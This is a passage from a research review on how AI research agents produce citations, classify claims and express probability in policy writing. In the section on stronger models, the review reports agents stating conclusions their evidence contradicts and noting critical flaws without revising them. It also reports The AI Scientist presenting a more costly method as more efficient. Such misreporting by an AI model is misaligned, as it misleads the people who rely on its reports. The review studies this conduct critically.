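|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, snippets | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Searcher, summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter (writes the first draft) | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

The parts that handled one document at a time did best. AI-Q's search summaries, which combine all the pages a query returns, did badly.

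When a sentence in a final report was not supported by its citations, the study traced the mistake back through the agent to where it began. In AI-Q, 84.7% of these mistakes began with the orchestrator and 14.8% with the researcher. The orchestrator's share was 52.6% in MS-Agent and 100% in TrajectoryKit.

AI-Q's orchestrator caused most of the final mistakes, even though its researcher was wrong more than twice as often. One reason is that the orchestrator doesn't use everything in the notes. The tracing rule probably contributes too. It starts at the final report and stops at the first mistake, so when both parts mishandled a sentence, it counts the mistake only against the orchestrator.

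The systems also made different kinds of mistakes. Hallucinations made up about 31% of the mistakes in AI-Q's final reports and 11% in MS-Agent's, and the rest were faulty citations. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small open model, 95% of the mistakes were hallucinations, often a precise statistic attached to a source that does not contain it.

Graduate students labelled 50 of AI-Q's sentences to check the judge. They agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.71. The judge matched their final label on 76% of the sentences, so about a quarter of its individual verdicts are doubtful. This check did not cover the other two systems.

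None of the four labels identifies an inference. The judge may combine passages from several documents for support, so the "eleven months" sentence would pass if it cited both pages. The false sentence in the draft would count as a hallucination, like an invented statistic. An agent could score perfectly on this test even if readers couldn't tell its inferences from its sources' statements.

Hirsch and colleagues then tried two fixes on AI-Q with 50 questions. One gave the orchestrator the raw snippets instead of the researcher's notes. The other added the instruction "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations." Each fix raised *citation recall* from about 65% to 70%, and report quality hardly changed. Citation recall is the share of sentences needing a citation that their cited sources support. Each average has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so chance may explain part of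 the gain.

The added instruction is not ideal for policy work. An agent that follows it literally must either leave out its own conclusions or attach a source to them, which would hide that it inferred them. It might work better to allow uncited conclusions if the agent labels them and names their premises, but the study did not test such an instruction.

### What stronger models fix

Better models seem to invent less evidence but still make unsupported claims. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems on 100 research tasks, most of them built from recent scientific papers. The models included Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.7-max. Another agent examined the reports, code, logs and data from all 800 runs, and agreed fairly well with human experts on a sample of 50 (kappa 0.75).

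Made-up results appeared in 3 of the 100 runs with Claude Opus 4.8 and in 36 of those with Qwen3.7-max, but unsupported claims were about equally common in all eight systems. In 77.5% of all runs, the agent drew a conclusion that its method did not support. The agent's own files already contained the evidence against most of these claims, but the agent never compared the two.

In 82.5% of runs, the agent wrote down a critical flaw in its own work and then left the conclusion unchanged. These were scientific tasks with code and data, so the rates don't carry over to policy briefs. An agent writing a brief could well have the same weakness, since it also produces notes that it could compare with its draft.

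### References that do not exist

An invented reference is a different fault from an unmarked inference, and it is easier to detect because anyone can search for the cited work.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the web addresses that ten commercial systems cited in answers to research questions. They counted an address as hallucinated if it did not open and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web, had no copy of it. Between 3.0% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search) and 13.3% (Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode) of the addresses met that definition and had probably never existed. In total, 5.4% to 18.5% of the addresses failed to open, including those of real pages that had since gone offline.

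Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, but the archive is incomplete, so a real page that vanished before the archive saved it would count as hallucinated and raise the rate. The abstract also gives 53,090 addresses for the ten systems, while the paper's counts for those systems add up to 23,269.

The paper reports that deep research agents invent addresses more often than models that only search (10.7% against 4.8%). The comparison covers only two agents, and nearly three-quarters of their addresses came from Google's. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5% of its addresses, below the average for the models that only search. The result is therefore better evidence about one Google product, now out of date, than about deep research agents in general.

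Dead links are easy to reduce. Rao and colleagues gave GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 a small program that tests whether a link opens and looks it up in the archive. The share of links confirmed dead fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For 10–20% of links, though, the result was inconclusive, often because a site blocks automated visitors. The program also doesn't read the page, so it wouldn't catch the false sentence about New York and the EU.

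Invented references have also spread through the research literature. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four archives. They searched for each title in large scholarly databases and then in Google Scholar. Such searches miss some real works, so the team counted only the excess over the share of titles that were missing before language models came into wide use.

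| Archive | Main fields | Estimated invented references, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| SSRN | Social science, law, humanities | 1.91% |
| arXiv | Mathematics, physics, computing | 0.39% |
| PubMed Central | Published biomedical papers | 0.27% |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% |

Zhao and colleagues use these trends to project 146,932 invented references in the four archives for all of 2025. Their method can't show that a model invented any particular reference. The evidence that language models are responsible is the timing and the higher rates of invented references in fields and papers that show more signs of AI writing.

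SSRN is the most relevant archive for governance writing because it holds working papers in law and social science. Its rate of invented references was about five times that of the next-highest archive. Review before publication removed few of these errors. When the researchers traced biology preprints to their published versions, 85.3% of the invented references remained.

These rates are lower than the 3–13% for commercial systems, but the two studies measured different things. Rao and colleagues examined web addresses in raw output, while Zhao and colleagues examined titles in papers that people had submitted under their own names, many of them written without AI. Zhao and colleagues did not measure such errors in government reports, but they plausibly expect them to be more common there, because there is no index for checking the factual claims in a policy memo.

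### Three government cases

Invented references have appeared in official documents in at least three countries since 2025, and the evidence that AI produced them varies by case.

The consulting firm Deloitte wrote a 526-page report on health staffing for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, which paid just under $1.6 million for it. Paoli (2025) reports in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* that a local news outlet found that the report cited papers that do not exist and credited real researchers with work they had not done. Deloitte stated that AI did not write the report but was "selectively used to support a small number of research citations". Its statement did not attribute the false references to AI.

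Paoli also describes an earlier Deloitte report for the Australian government that cited invented papers and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte disclosed in the revised version that it had used an OpenAI model, and it had to refund part of its fee.

**South Africa.** The communications department published a draft national AI policy for comment on April 10, 2026. The minister, Solly Malatsi, announced its withdrawal on April 26, according to the law firm Fasken's *The hallucinatory irony of it all* (2026). At least 10% of the draft's academic references were fictitious, according to *Withdrawal of South Africa draft AI policy* (2026), a note by another law firm, DLA Piper. Malatsi called AI-generated citations "the most plausible explanation", Reuters reported in *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026).

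That is an inference by the person responsible for the document, so AI use is likely but not established. The Reuters headline leaves out the doubt, and ITWeb (2026) also describes the references as AI-hallucinated without qualification. ITWeb reports that the formal withdrawal came in a government notice dated June 12, about seven weeks after the minister announced it.

The U.S. Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued new conditions for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy in June 2026. Two counties and two non-profit organisations sued. On August 19, Judge Christopher Cooper of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia concluded in his *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) that the new policy was probably unlawful. His *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) forbids HHS to implement it until the court gives a final ruling. Cooper declined to restore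 grants that HHS had already ended, and warned that his conclusions at this early stage might change.

Cooper also wrote in the opinion that the studies HHS cited "appear either not to exist or not to support the propositions" attached to them, and called this "a hallmark of AI generated citations". Public Citizen, whose lawyers represent the plaintiffs, quotes the passage. According to Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026), of seven cited articles, two seemed to be made up and three were not in the journals named.

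Cooper describes how the references look but does not find that HHS used AI. HHS did not immediately respond when Education Week (2026) asked for comment on the ruling. AI use is therefore suspected but not established. The Techdirt headline goes much further than the order, which blocks a policy and does not mention AI. The full headline of *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (Vohnoutka, 2026) describes the judge as "finding" that HHS used fake sources, but the opinion uses the word "appear".

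### Auditing each claim

Rasheed and colleagues propose that research agents keep a record for every claim, which a reader could check without repeating the research. Ordinary logs are not enough, because they list the searches and programs an agent ran but not how it reached its conclusions. For example, The AI Scientist, a system that designs experiments and writes papers, was given the task of reducing the resources needed to train neural networks. Its method used 23% more computation and took 18% longer, yet its paper cited better accuracy to claim improved efficiency. The logs contained the results but did not explain why the system interpreted them as an improvement in efficiency.

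The proposed record is a graph with three kinds of entry. *Source* entries hold an excerpt, its address and the date. *Reasoning* entries hold an inference, its type (deduction, induction or synthesis) and the model that made it. *Claim* entries hold the statements in the final report. Labelled links show whether one entry supports, contradicts, refines or is a prerequisite for another. The reasoning entries matter most here because they record inferences separately from sources.

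Four measures then score the report.

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Claims with a complete recorded path back to sources ÷ all claims |
| Soundness | Citations whose source supports the claim ÷ all citations |
| Contradiction transparency | Conflicts in the evidence that the report discloses ÷ all conflicts in the evidence |
| Audit effort | Average minutes an expert needs to check a claim |

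To measure soundness, a program estimates how strongly each source supports the claim, from 0 to 1, and counts the citation as valid if the estimate is above a chosen threshold. Measuring audit effort requires timed tests with experts, although Rasheed and colleagues suggest counting the steps and sources behind a claim as a quick substitute. They call an agent auditable only if checking its claims takes far less effort than producing them.

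As defined, the soundness measure doesn't distinguish a careful inference from a false one. In the New York example, suppose a brief cites the code page for New York's date, Mills for the EU's date, and both for the "eleven months" inference. The first two of these four citations are sound, but neither page alone supports the comparison, so soundness is 2/4, or 0.5. The score is still 0.5 if the false sentence from the draft replaces the inference.

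The graph contains the information needed for a better score. An auditor could check first that each source supports the premise taken from it, then whether the premises support the conclusion. The careful inference would pass both checks, and the false sentence would fail the second.

Contradiction transparency also has a gap, because its formula counts only conflicts between two sources and would miss the false sentence about the EU, which conflicts with one of its own sources. The paper's worked example does count conflicts between a source and a claim, so the formula probably needs correcting. Someone would also have to find all the conflicts before calculating what share of them the report disclosed.

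In the worked example, an answer with explicit reasoning entries scores a perfect 1.0 on the first three measures, and an answer without them scores 0.33, 0.25 and 0. This example shows how the measures behave, but it doesn't show whether real agents would improve or how long experts would take.

Rasheed and colleagues also answer the objection that bigger models will make such records unnecessary. They argue that a reader needs to know which source supports a claim even when the claim is correct. The results from Fei and colleagues also weigh against the objection, since the stronger models still made unsupported claims.

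A reasoning entry may have played no part in producing the conclusion, just like an assumption that an AI tool prints for an analyst. Rasheed and colleagues want agents to record the steps while they write and the system to block any claim that fails a check. Blocking seems necessary because the agents in Fei and colleagues' study often noted a flaw and kept the conclusion. But the system first has to divide the report into claims and decide which of them repeat a source and which add an inference.

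## How well do models sort claims by type when asked?

Labelling the claims in a finished text is easier than marking them while drafting, because the model only has to choose each label from a list. Small models trained for this task now match human labels about 85% of the time. But the datasets behind these scores were built for other purposes, and none distinguishes between law, findings, inferences and proposals.

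### Comments on a debt-collection rule

One of the datasets closest to policy writing comes from US rulemaking, in which a federal agency publishes a proposed rule and invites the public to comment. *A Corpus of eRulemaking User Comments for Measuring Evaluability of Arguments* (Park and Cardie, 2018) presents 731 comments on a debt-collection rule, most of them probably from consumers. Annotators divided the comments into 4,931 sentences and clauses and labeled each one.

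| Label | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Value | A judgment that does not propose an action | 44.3% |
| Testimony | A fact about the writer's own state or experience | 22.7% |
| Policy | A specific action that someone should take | 16.5% |
| Fact | Any other claim that objective evidence could settle now | 15.9% |
| Reference | A citation or web address | 0.6% |

Two people labelled each comment independently, and a third settled their disagreements. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.648, which, given the share of each label, means that the two chose the same label about 75% of the time. Most of their disagreements were about whether something was a value or a testimony, or a value or a fact. For example, one commenter called it unfortunate that debt collectors "are allowed to deny due process", and the annotators had to decide whether the commenter mainly wanted to complain or to state a fact.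 Smaller units would have separated the complaint from the fact, but Park and Cardie point out that they would also have made it harder for a program to divide the text.

Researchers usually score models on this corpus with *macro F1*. For each label, F1 combines the share of the model's uses of that label that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. Macro F1 is the average of these scores, with each label weighted equally, however rare it is. A model that answered "value" every time would be right 44% of the time but have a macro F1 of 12%.

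A table in *Argument Mining using BERT and Self-Attention based Embeddings* (Srivastava, Bhatnagar and Goel, 2023) lists F1 scores between 0.63 and 0.86 for early systems. For *Argument Mining with Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025), Cabessa, Hernault and Mushtaq fine-tuned eight versions of open models. The best, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, reached a macro F1 of 0.873. A 70-billion-parameter Llama did no better (0.870), and three of the eight scored below 0.80.

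Cabessa and colleagues give the previous record as 82.5%, although Srivastava and colleagues list an earlier 0.86. The studies may have split the data or averaged the scores differently, so the real gain from larger models could be small. The score also depends heavily on the rarest label, references. Srivastava and colleagues' test set had only 8 references among 1,233 items, and missing one would lower the macro F1 by about 1.3 points. In a policy brief, missing a reference such as a web address matters far less than mistaking a proposal for law, but macro F1 doesn't reflect this difference.

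The task was also easier than it would be in practice. The prompt marked where each claim began and ended, but a model checking a real brief would first have to find the claims.

None of the five labels means "inference". The corpus instead records inferences as links, in which one statement is a reason for another. These links would help most in spotting inferences, but they are the least reliable part of the corpus. Annotators agreed on them much less than on the labels (alpha 0.441), and models also predict them poorly. The best macro F1 for deciding which statements are linked was 72.3%. Only about 3% of possible pairs are linked, so a model can score nearly 100% on the unlinked pairs, and its F1 on the linked pairs must then be around 45–50%.

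### Labels made for other purposes

In *Argument Identification in Public Comments from eRulemaking*, Eidelman and Grom (2019) wanted to help agencies find the objections in large numbers of comments. Three regulatory experts read about 20,000 comments and defined 12 specific argument types, such as "burdensome", "overreach" and "disputed information", plus 4 generic ones for support and opposition. A rule-based program then labelled about 1.8 million sentences and classed more than 87% of them as neutral.

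These labels show what a commenter objects to, but not what kind of claim the objection is. For example, one commenter wrote that a rule on carbon dioxide was illegal and went "far beyond the narrow boundaries" of a section of the Clean Air Act, and the comment is labeled "overreach". In a policy brief, the same sentence would be an inference about the law, though it sounds like a statement of law.

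A much larger dataset has a similar gap. For *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments on federal rules and used a language model to extract 13.6 million claims. They define a claim as a statement about "an existing or hypothetical provision", so a description of current law and a wish for a new rule both count. They extracted from the rules only what people must, may or must not do, and left out the agencies' reasons, which many comments attack. Human annotators checked 50 labels from each of eleven steps and found 95% correct, but those steps concern finding and matching claims, not sorting them by type.

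*LAMUS* (Wang, Pobbathi and Chen, 2026) separates law from fact in court opinions by sorting sentences into fact, issue, rule/law/holding, analysis, conclusion and other. The paper tested models on 4,042 sentences from Texas criminal cases. Llama 3 (8B) got 65.4% right when the prompt only defined the labels, and 75.9% when it also asked for a justification and a confidence score. Adding labelled examples to the prompt lowered the score to 45.8%, and fine-tuning raised it to 85.3%. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.41% with all three prompts, well below the 17% expected from guessing among six labels. The scoring program probably could not read its answers, which the paper mentions as a possible cause.

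Some of the models' errors may come from conflicting definitions. Under the annotators' guidelines, a sentence that cites a law and applies it to the case counts as rule/law/holding, but the models' prompt classed "application of law to fact" as analysis. A model that followed the prompt would therefore be marked wrong on such sentences.

The human labels needed correcting too. GPT-4 flagged 1,058 sentences as possibly mislabelled, and reviewers who reread them in context confirmed 273 errors. After further checks by hand, Wang and colleagues estimated that 785 labels, or 19.4%, had been wrong. GPT-4 had therefore missed about two-thirds of the errors, and about three-quarters of its flags were false alarms. Against the uncorrected labels, even a perfect classifier would have scored only about 81%. The abstract states that the check "corrects nearly 20% of annotation errors". A brief that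 copied this would confuse the share of labels that were wrong with the share of errors corrected.

*FACTAPPEAL* (Mor-Lan, Sheafer and Shenhav, 2025) labels the support that news reports give for their factual claims. Annotators marked whether each factual claim in 3,226 sentences had a source and, if so, what type, such as a witness, an official, an expert or an expert document. The annotators agreed well (kappa 0.82). The best model, Gemma 2 (9B), reached a macro F1 of 0.73 across all tags. It did better at telling whether a claim had a source, scoring 0.85 for claims with a source and 0.89 for claims without one.

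This scheme is useful for provenance, but it leaves out value judgments and calls to action, so most proposals would get no label. Forecasts are also hard to label. When Elon Musk says that a Starship will one day land on Mars, the scheme treats the sentence as a fact without a source, because the news is that Musk said it. When an official at the US Environmental Protection Agency describes what the agency will do, the scheme treats the official as the source of a fact. The label depends on whether the article relies on the speaker's authority, which is often unclear from the sentence alone.

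The table shows where the four claim types would probably go in each scheme.

| Scheme | Established law | Empirical finding | Writer's inference | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and Cardie | Fact | Fact | Fact or value, sometimes with a link to a reason | Policy |
| Eidelman and Grom | No label of its own | No label of its own | Spread over the objections | Spread over the objections and requests |
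| Wang and colleagues | Rule/law/holding | Fact | Analysis or conclusion, but rule/law/holding if it cites a law | No label of its own |
| Mor-Lan and colleagues | Fact, perhaps with an official as source | Fact, perhaps with an expert or study as source | Fact, if it describes the world | Usually unlabelled |

Only the debt-collection corpus has a clear label for proposals, and only the court scheme has one for law. The court scheme uses that same label for statutes, earlier court decisions and sentences that reason from either, and none of the schemes records a rule's legal status on a given date. Combining the two schemes would be a better starting point than either alone, but someone would have to relabel the texts, because "fact" in the debt-collection corpus includes what is labeled law in the court scheme.

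Models can also sort rules by whether they require, permit or forbid something. *PolicyKG* (2026) reports that Mistral 7B, a small open model, correctly sorted 86.9% of 443 rules from an institution's policies without any training examples. A classifier trained on those policies did better. Sorting rules this way would show whether a model had changed "the Attorney General may sue" to "must sue", but not whether the rule came from a statute or a bill.

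Newer and larger models may do better on all these labels, but the wording of the prompt still affects large models' accuracy. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026) tested how well models up to GPT-5.2 classify sentences as arguing for a position, against it or neither. GPT-OSS 120B, a large open model, correctly classified between 71.1% and 79.4% of the sentences about abortion, depending on which of four prompts it received.

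### Reporting a belief without judging it

A brief often has to state what someone believes without endorsing or correcting it. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can do this with KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions built from 500 true sentences and 500 false ones. In one task, the user writes, "I believe that cracking your knuckles will give you arthritis", and then asks the model whether the user believes it. The correct answer is yes, since the user has just said so, but GPT-4o answered that it could not tell.

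On average, the 15 models confirmed 92.1% of users' true beliefs but only 54.4% of their false ones. They did better when the false belief belonged to someone else, such as "James" or "Mary" (80.7%). GPT-4o also failed to confirm a user's true belief about the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, which was too recent for its training data. A statement about a newly enacted law could cause the same failure.

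All 15 models are now old. The 2025 journal version is titled *Language Models Cannot Reliably Distinguish Belief from Knowledge and Fact*, according to the references in *Assertion and Belief* (2026), but a follow-up suggests that this title is too broad.

In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) put the belief question to ten open models in 18 wordings. The gap in accuracy between true and false claims depended heavily on the verb. With "I believe", the models were 28 points more accurate when the claim was true. The gap grew to 50 points with "I vaguely remember", but with "I seriously doubt" the models were 14 points more accurate when the claim was false.

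The user's stated confidence affected accuracy only at the top of the scale. In the five largest models, accuracy on false claims was at least 73% when users said they were 0% to 80% confident, but dropped by 18 to 48 percentage points when they said they were "100% confident".

When asked what type of claim a statement is, the models seem to judge whether it is true instead. Another model classified a sample of their written reasoning, and about 43% of it checked whether the claim was true. On false claims, answers with such a check were right 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest. Some prompts could have caused both the checking and the errors, so Nguyen and Salim also varied the instruction. The table shows accuracy on false claims.

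| Wording | No instruction | Must fact-check | May fact-check | Must not fact-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believe, think, suppose, am certain | 48.3% | 37.2% | 56.8% | 80.7% |
| Vaguely remember | 33.4% | 25.0% | 39.3% | 62.0% |
| Am 80% confident | 57.0% | 36.0% | 59.1% | 81.5% |
| Seriously doubt | 69.1% | 61.2% | 72.0% | 80.6% |

A single instruction corrects much of the failure, so the models have more of the ability than the original test showed. But the right answer in this task is always "yes", so an instruction that only made the models more likely to say yes would also raise the scores. The study used single questions instead of conversations and didn't test any closed models, such as GPT or Claude.

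Newer open models still make this mistake. The ten models, which include the Qwen 3.5 family released in 2026, averaged slightly lower than the 2024 models on false claims with plain belief verbs. The comparison is loose because the 2024 group included larger closed models. It is unknown whether today's best models still make the mistake.

For policy work, the result suggests asking the model first to record who claims what, without judging whether the claims are true, and then to check the claims in a separate request. A single request to "summarise and fact-check" the arguments for a bill could well make the summary less faithful.

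### Two reports from one owner

A model may also have to decide whether a factual claim has enough support to be stated as established. Newsrooms and analysts often want two independent sources, and two websites with the same owner may not be independent. *Concept-Grounded Attention* (Duggal, Ramanna and Vassiliades, 2026) tested whether models could apply such a rule.

They invented companies, news outlets and four publishing groups, so that models could not rely on memory. Outlets in the same group had unrelated names, and only an ownership register showed which belonged together. A claim counted as established if outlets from two groups had reported it. If only one group had, the right answer was "unconfirmed", and if the outlet had retracted the claim, the right answer was "unknown". The models received the information in one of three forms:

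- raw news reports and the ownership register;
- a list of claims with their sources;
- a list of claims with a status that a program had already worked out from the rule.

Three large models received the rule in their instructions. A very small one, flan-t5-small, learned the task from 2,000 examples instead. The table shows how often each model made an unsupported assertion, meaning that it stated an unconfirmed claim as fact, relied on a retracted claim, or preferred an unconfirmed claim to an established rival.

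| Model | Raw reports | Claims with sources | Claims with status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.0% | 67.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 19.0% | 65.7% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 53.7% | 67.0% | 5.0% |
| flan-t5-small, fine-tuned | 28.1% | 23.6% | 0.1% |

When the small model worked from raw reports, all its unsupported assertions came from unconfirmed claims. It stated 84% of those claims as fact because it counted two outlets with the same owner as two sources. The large models made the same mistake even though their instructions explained the rule.

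Duggal and colleagues found that the models did worse with the tidy list of claims and sources than with the raw reports. With the list, the models relied on retracted claims in almost every case. Three kinds of case allowed an unsupported assertion, and the large models seem to have failed nearly all cases of two kinds, those with unconfirmed claims and those with retracted claims, which would explain the rates near 67%.

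To get the near-perfect scores in the last column, the models mostly had to copy the status they were given, because the program that supplied it used the same rule that defined the right answers. Even so, GPT-OSS often answered "unknown" when the status was "unconfirmed", which kept its accuracy at 86.4%. The data were synthetic, and the researchers work for a company that develops this kind of system. In real news, shared ownership is often hidden, and two independent publishers may still copy the same press release.

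The models failed with raw reports even though they had everything they needed to apply the rule. A drafting system should probably use a program to count independent sources wherever it has reliable ownership data, and give the model the result. Similarly, models that judged outdated technical standards did best when a correct register supplied the status. The program determines how well supported a claim is, which is labelled separately from the claim's type.

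### Confusions that recur

**Law and finding.** Park and Cardie's examples of "fact" include a statement that courts have let debt collectors use arbitration to avoid a legal provision. The label also covers a claim about how long a process takes, because evidence can settle either. The guidelines for the court opinions note the same overlap, since it is a fact that a law contains the words someone quotes from it. A policy reader needs different evidence for a statement of law than for a finding.

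**Law and inference.** Consider this sentence:

> New York's Act lets smaller developers mislead the public without penalty.

This sentence is the writer's interpretation of a penalty clause that names only large developers. The court scheme would put it under rule/law/holding because it refers to a law. Annotators of the debt-collection comments might choose "fact", or "value" if they read "lets" as a complaint. A model trained on either set could learn to treat the name of a statute as a sign of established law, and would then miss the inferences that most need a label.

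**Proposal, duty and forecast.** Words like "should" cause a different problem:

> Large developers should publish their safety frameworks by January 2027.

"Developers should be ready by the deadline" could be a recommendation, a loose description of a legal duty, or a prediction. Park and Cardie note that policy statements typically contain "should" or "ought to", so a model trained on their corpus would probably label the sentence a proposal in all three cases. It might also miss a proposal without those words, such as "The agency would gain the power to block risky training runs."

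**A report and an endorsement.** The last of these sentences names its source but is still ambiguous:

> As Amodei argues, pausing AI development is infeasible.

"Amodei argues that pausing is infeasible" only reports an opinion. In "As Amodei argues, pausing is infeasible", the writer seems to agree, so the sentence contains both a report that anyone can check and an inference that the writer has adopted. A model that fact-checks opinions, as many did in the KaBLE tests, may label the claim that pausing is infeasible but not the report that Amodei argues it.

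These confusions arise because annotators and models usually have to choose one label per sentence, but a sentence can contain two types of claim, and its type can depend on a statute or source it doesn't quote. Splitting such sentences or allowing two labels would help, as would showing the model the surrounding text and the cited source. That takes more work and leaves more boundaries to disagree about, as Park and Cardie warned. But a labeller who sees only the sentence about New York's Act can't tell whether the claim comes from the Act or is the writer's inference.

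## Do models' confidence words match their reliability, and how do readers take them?

Suppose a model writes that Congress will *probably* pass a law on frontier AI in 2027. This raises three questions: what number the model attaches to "probably", whether its "probably" claims come true that often, and what a reader concludes from the word. A model could do well on any one of these and badly on the others. It might use "probably" to mean 70%, as its readers do, and still be right only half the time.

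### What number does a model attach to "likely"?

In 2024, how models interpreted probability phrases depended heavily on the model, the language and the sentence. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared models with 123 people on 17 such phrases. GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people on 11 phrases and GPT-4 on 12. GPT-4's median probability for "likely" was 15 points away from the human median, although the two agreed on "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even". GPT-4's median for "we doubt" differed by 40 points between English and Chinese, which matters to anyone who drafts in both languages.

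Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, gave people and ten language models sentences containing uncertainty phrases, such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today", and asked how likely Sonia thought rain was. Seven of the models answered much as people did. But when a sentence included a claim the model could judge from memory, the model's own estimate of whether it was true affected its answer far more than people's views affected theirs.

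The same thing happened in writing when the researchers gave ChatGPT two passages with the same structure, each describing a finding as "probable". In its headline for the climate change passage, ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" that humans were the main cause. For the passage linking vaccines to autism, it wrote that a study "suggests" a "possible link". Most readers would welcome that difference, but it resembles the softening that Zahraei and colleagues found when models summarised claims they disagreed with.

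In the most thorough test so far, *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, ten times each, to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 expressions, shown on its own. They compared the answers with averages from 20 earlier studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people did, and gave almost the same numbers as people for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain".

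"Possible" caused the most disagreement. Models put it at about 51 percent on average and people at about 37 percent, and the models also differed most from one another on this word. People also disagree about it, some reading it as close to zero and others as close to 50 percent. These results support Kent's restriction on the word.

For most of the other words, the models gave somewhat higher numbers than people. The paper reports figures for pairs of opposites, which would add up to 100 for a perfectly consistent speaker (for example, 80% for "likely" and 20% for "unlikely"). People's averages for these two words add up to 85 and the models' to about 96, so the models place them about 5 points higher on average. For "probable" and "improbable", the models are nearly 4 points higher.

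A reader may therefore infer a slightly lower probability than the model assigned. The effect on a policy brief should usually be small, because the ICD 203 band for "likely" is 25 points wide. The models' estimates were too high for both positive and negative words, although the abstract singles out negative words such as "unlikely". The bias for negative words was only 2.1 points larger on average, and Petridis and colleagues treat that difference as suggestive.

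They also asked the models to explain each number. This made most models more consistent from one attempt to the next but increased the differences between models. It also led to errors in two of the smaller models. GPT-5.4-nano sometimes put "impossible" at 50% and at least once at 90%. GPT-OSS 20B once gave "almost certain" a probability of 1%, because it was estimating how often the text of the question would turn up in ordinary writing.

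### From number to word and back

A model that drafts policy has to choose probability words as well as interpret them. Petridis and colleagues tested both together. They gave each model a number, asked for a word or short phrase that described it, and then asked in a separate query what number that phrase stood for. The round-trip error is the average gap between the two numbers over 150 trials per model.

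Some error is unavoidable because a speaker has fewer phrases than there are numbers to express. If a model uses k evenly spaced values, each covers a range of 100/k points, and the average distance from the middle of a range is 25/k. With 15 values, that is 1.7 points. A model that always answered 50, whatever the question, would have an average error of 25 points.

Another benchmark is the error that would remain if a writer applied ICD 203's seven probability bands perfectly and a reader took each word to mean the middle of its band. That error would average about 4.7 percentage points for probabilities from 1% to 99%.

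| Model | Average round-trip error, in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 9.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20.7 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 26.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.7 |

The best models lost about as little information as someone using the official scale perfectly would. Four small models, including Qwen 14B (26.3), did worse than a model that always answered 50. Three of the four still showed some relationship between the first and last numbers, although the evidence for Llama was borderline. Only Mistral's answers were clearly no better than chance.

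Smaller models seem to do much worse. GPT-5.4-nano's error was more than five times that of GPT-5.4, so if an agency switched to the cheapest version, its probability words could lose most of their meaning. Gemma 4 8B was also inconsistent, using about three different phrases in five attempts to express the same number.

### Are claims marked "likely" true that often?

A model can use "likely" consistently and still be wrong about what is likely. In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) tested this with seven models on seven sets of questions, including school mathematics, medical exams and court holdings. They based the meaning of each confidence phrase on how often the model was right when it used the phrase, rather than on a preset number. If a model's "fairly certain" answers to one batch of questions were right 80% of the time, they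 took the phrase to mean 80% confidence for that model.

They then checked whether that value held for new questions. If only 70% of the new "fairly certain" answers were right, the error for that phrase would be 10 points. For comparison, they asked the models to state their confidence as a number. The table shows the average calibration error, in percentage points.

| Model | Words, same dataset | Words, other datasets | Stated numbers |
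|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 4.8 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4o | 8.6 | 11.8 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.7 | 17.2 | 12.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.1 | 16.0 | 22.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 10.6 | 24.8 | 24.5 |
| Average of all seven | 8.2 | 17.7 | 16.6 |

The confidence words stayed fairly accurate on similar questions, but their error more than doubled when the subject changed. That larger error was more than three times the 5-point difference between how models and people read "likely" and "unlikely". A glossary that fixed the meaning of each word would therefore leave most of the problem unsolved.

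The model's stated numbers did no better overall than its confidence words. But the comparison favours the words, because the researchers used questions with known answers to work out what probability each word stood for, and took the numbers as the model gave them. A developer could correct the numbers in the same way.

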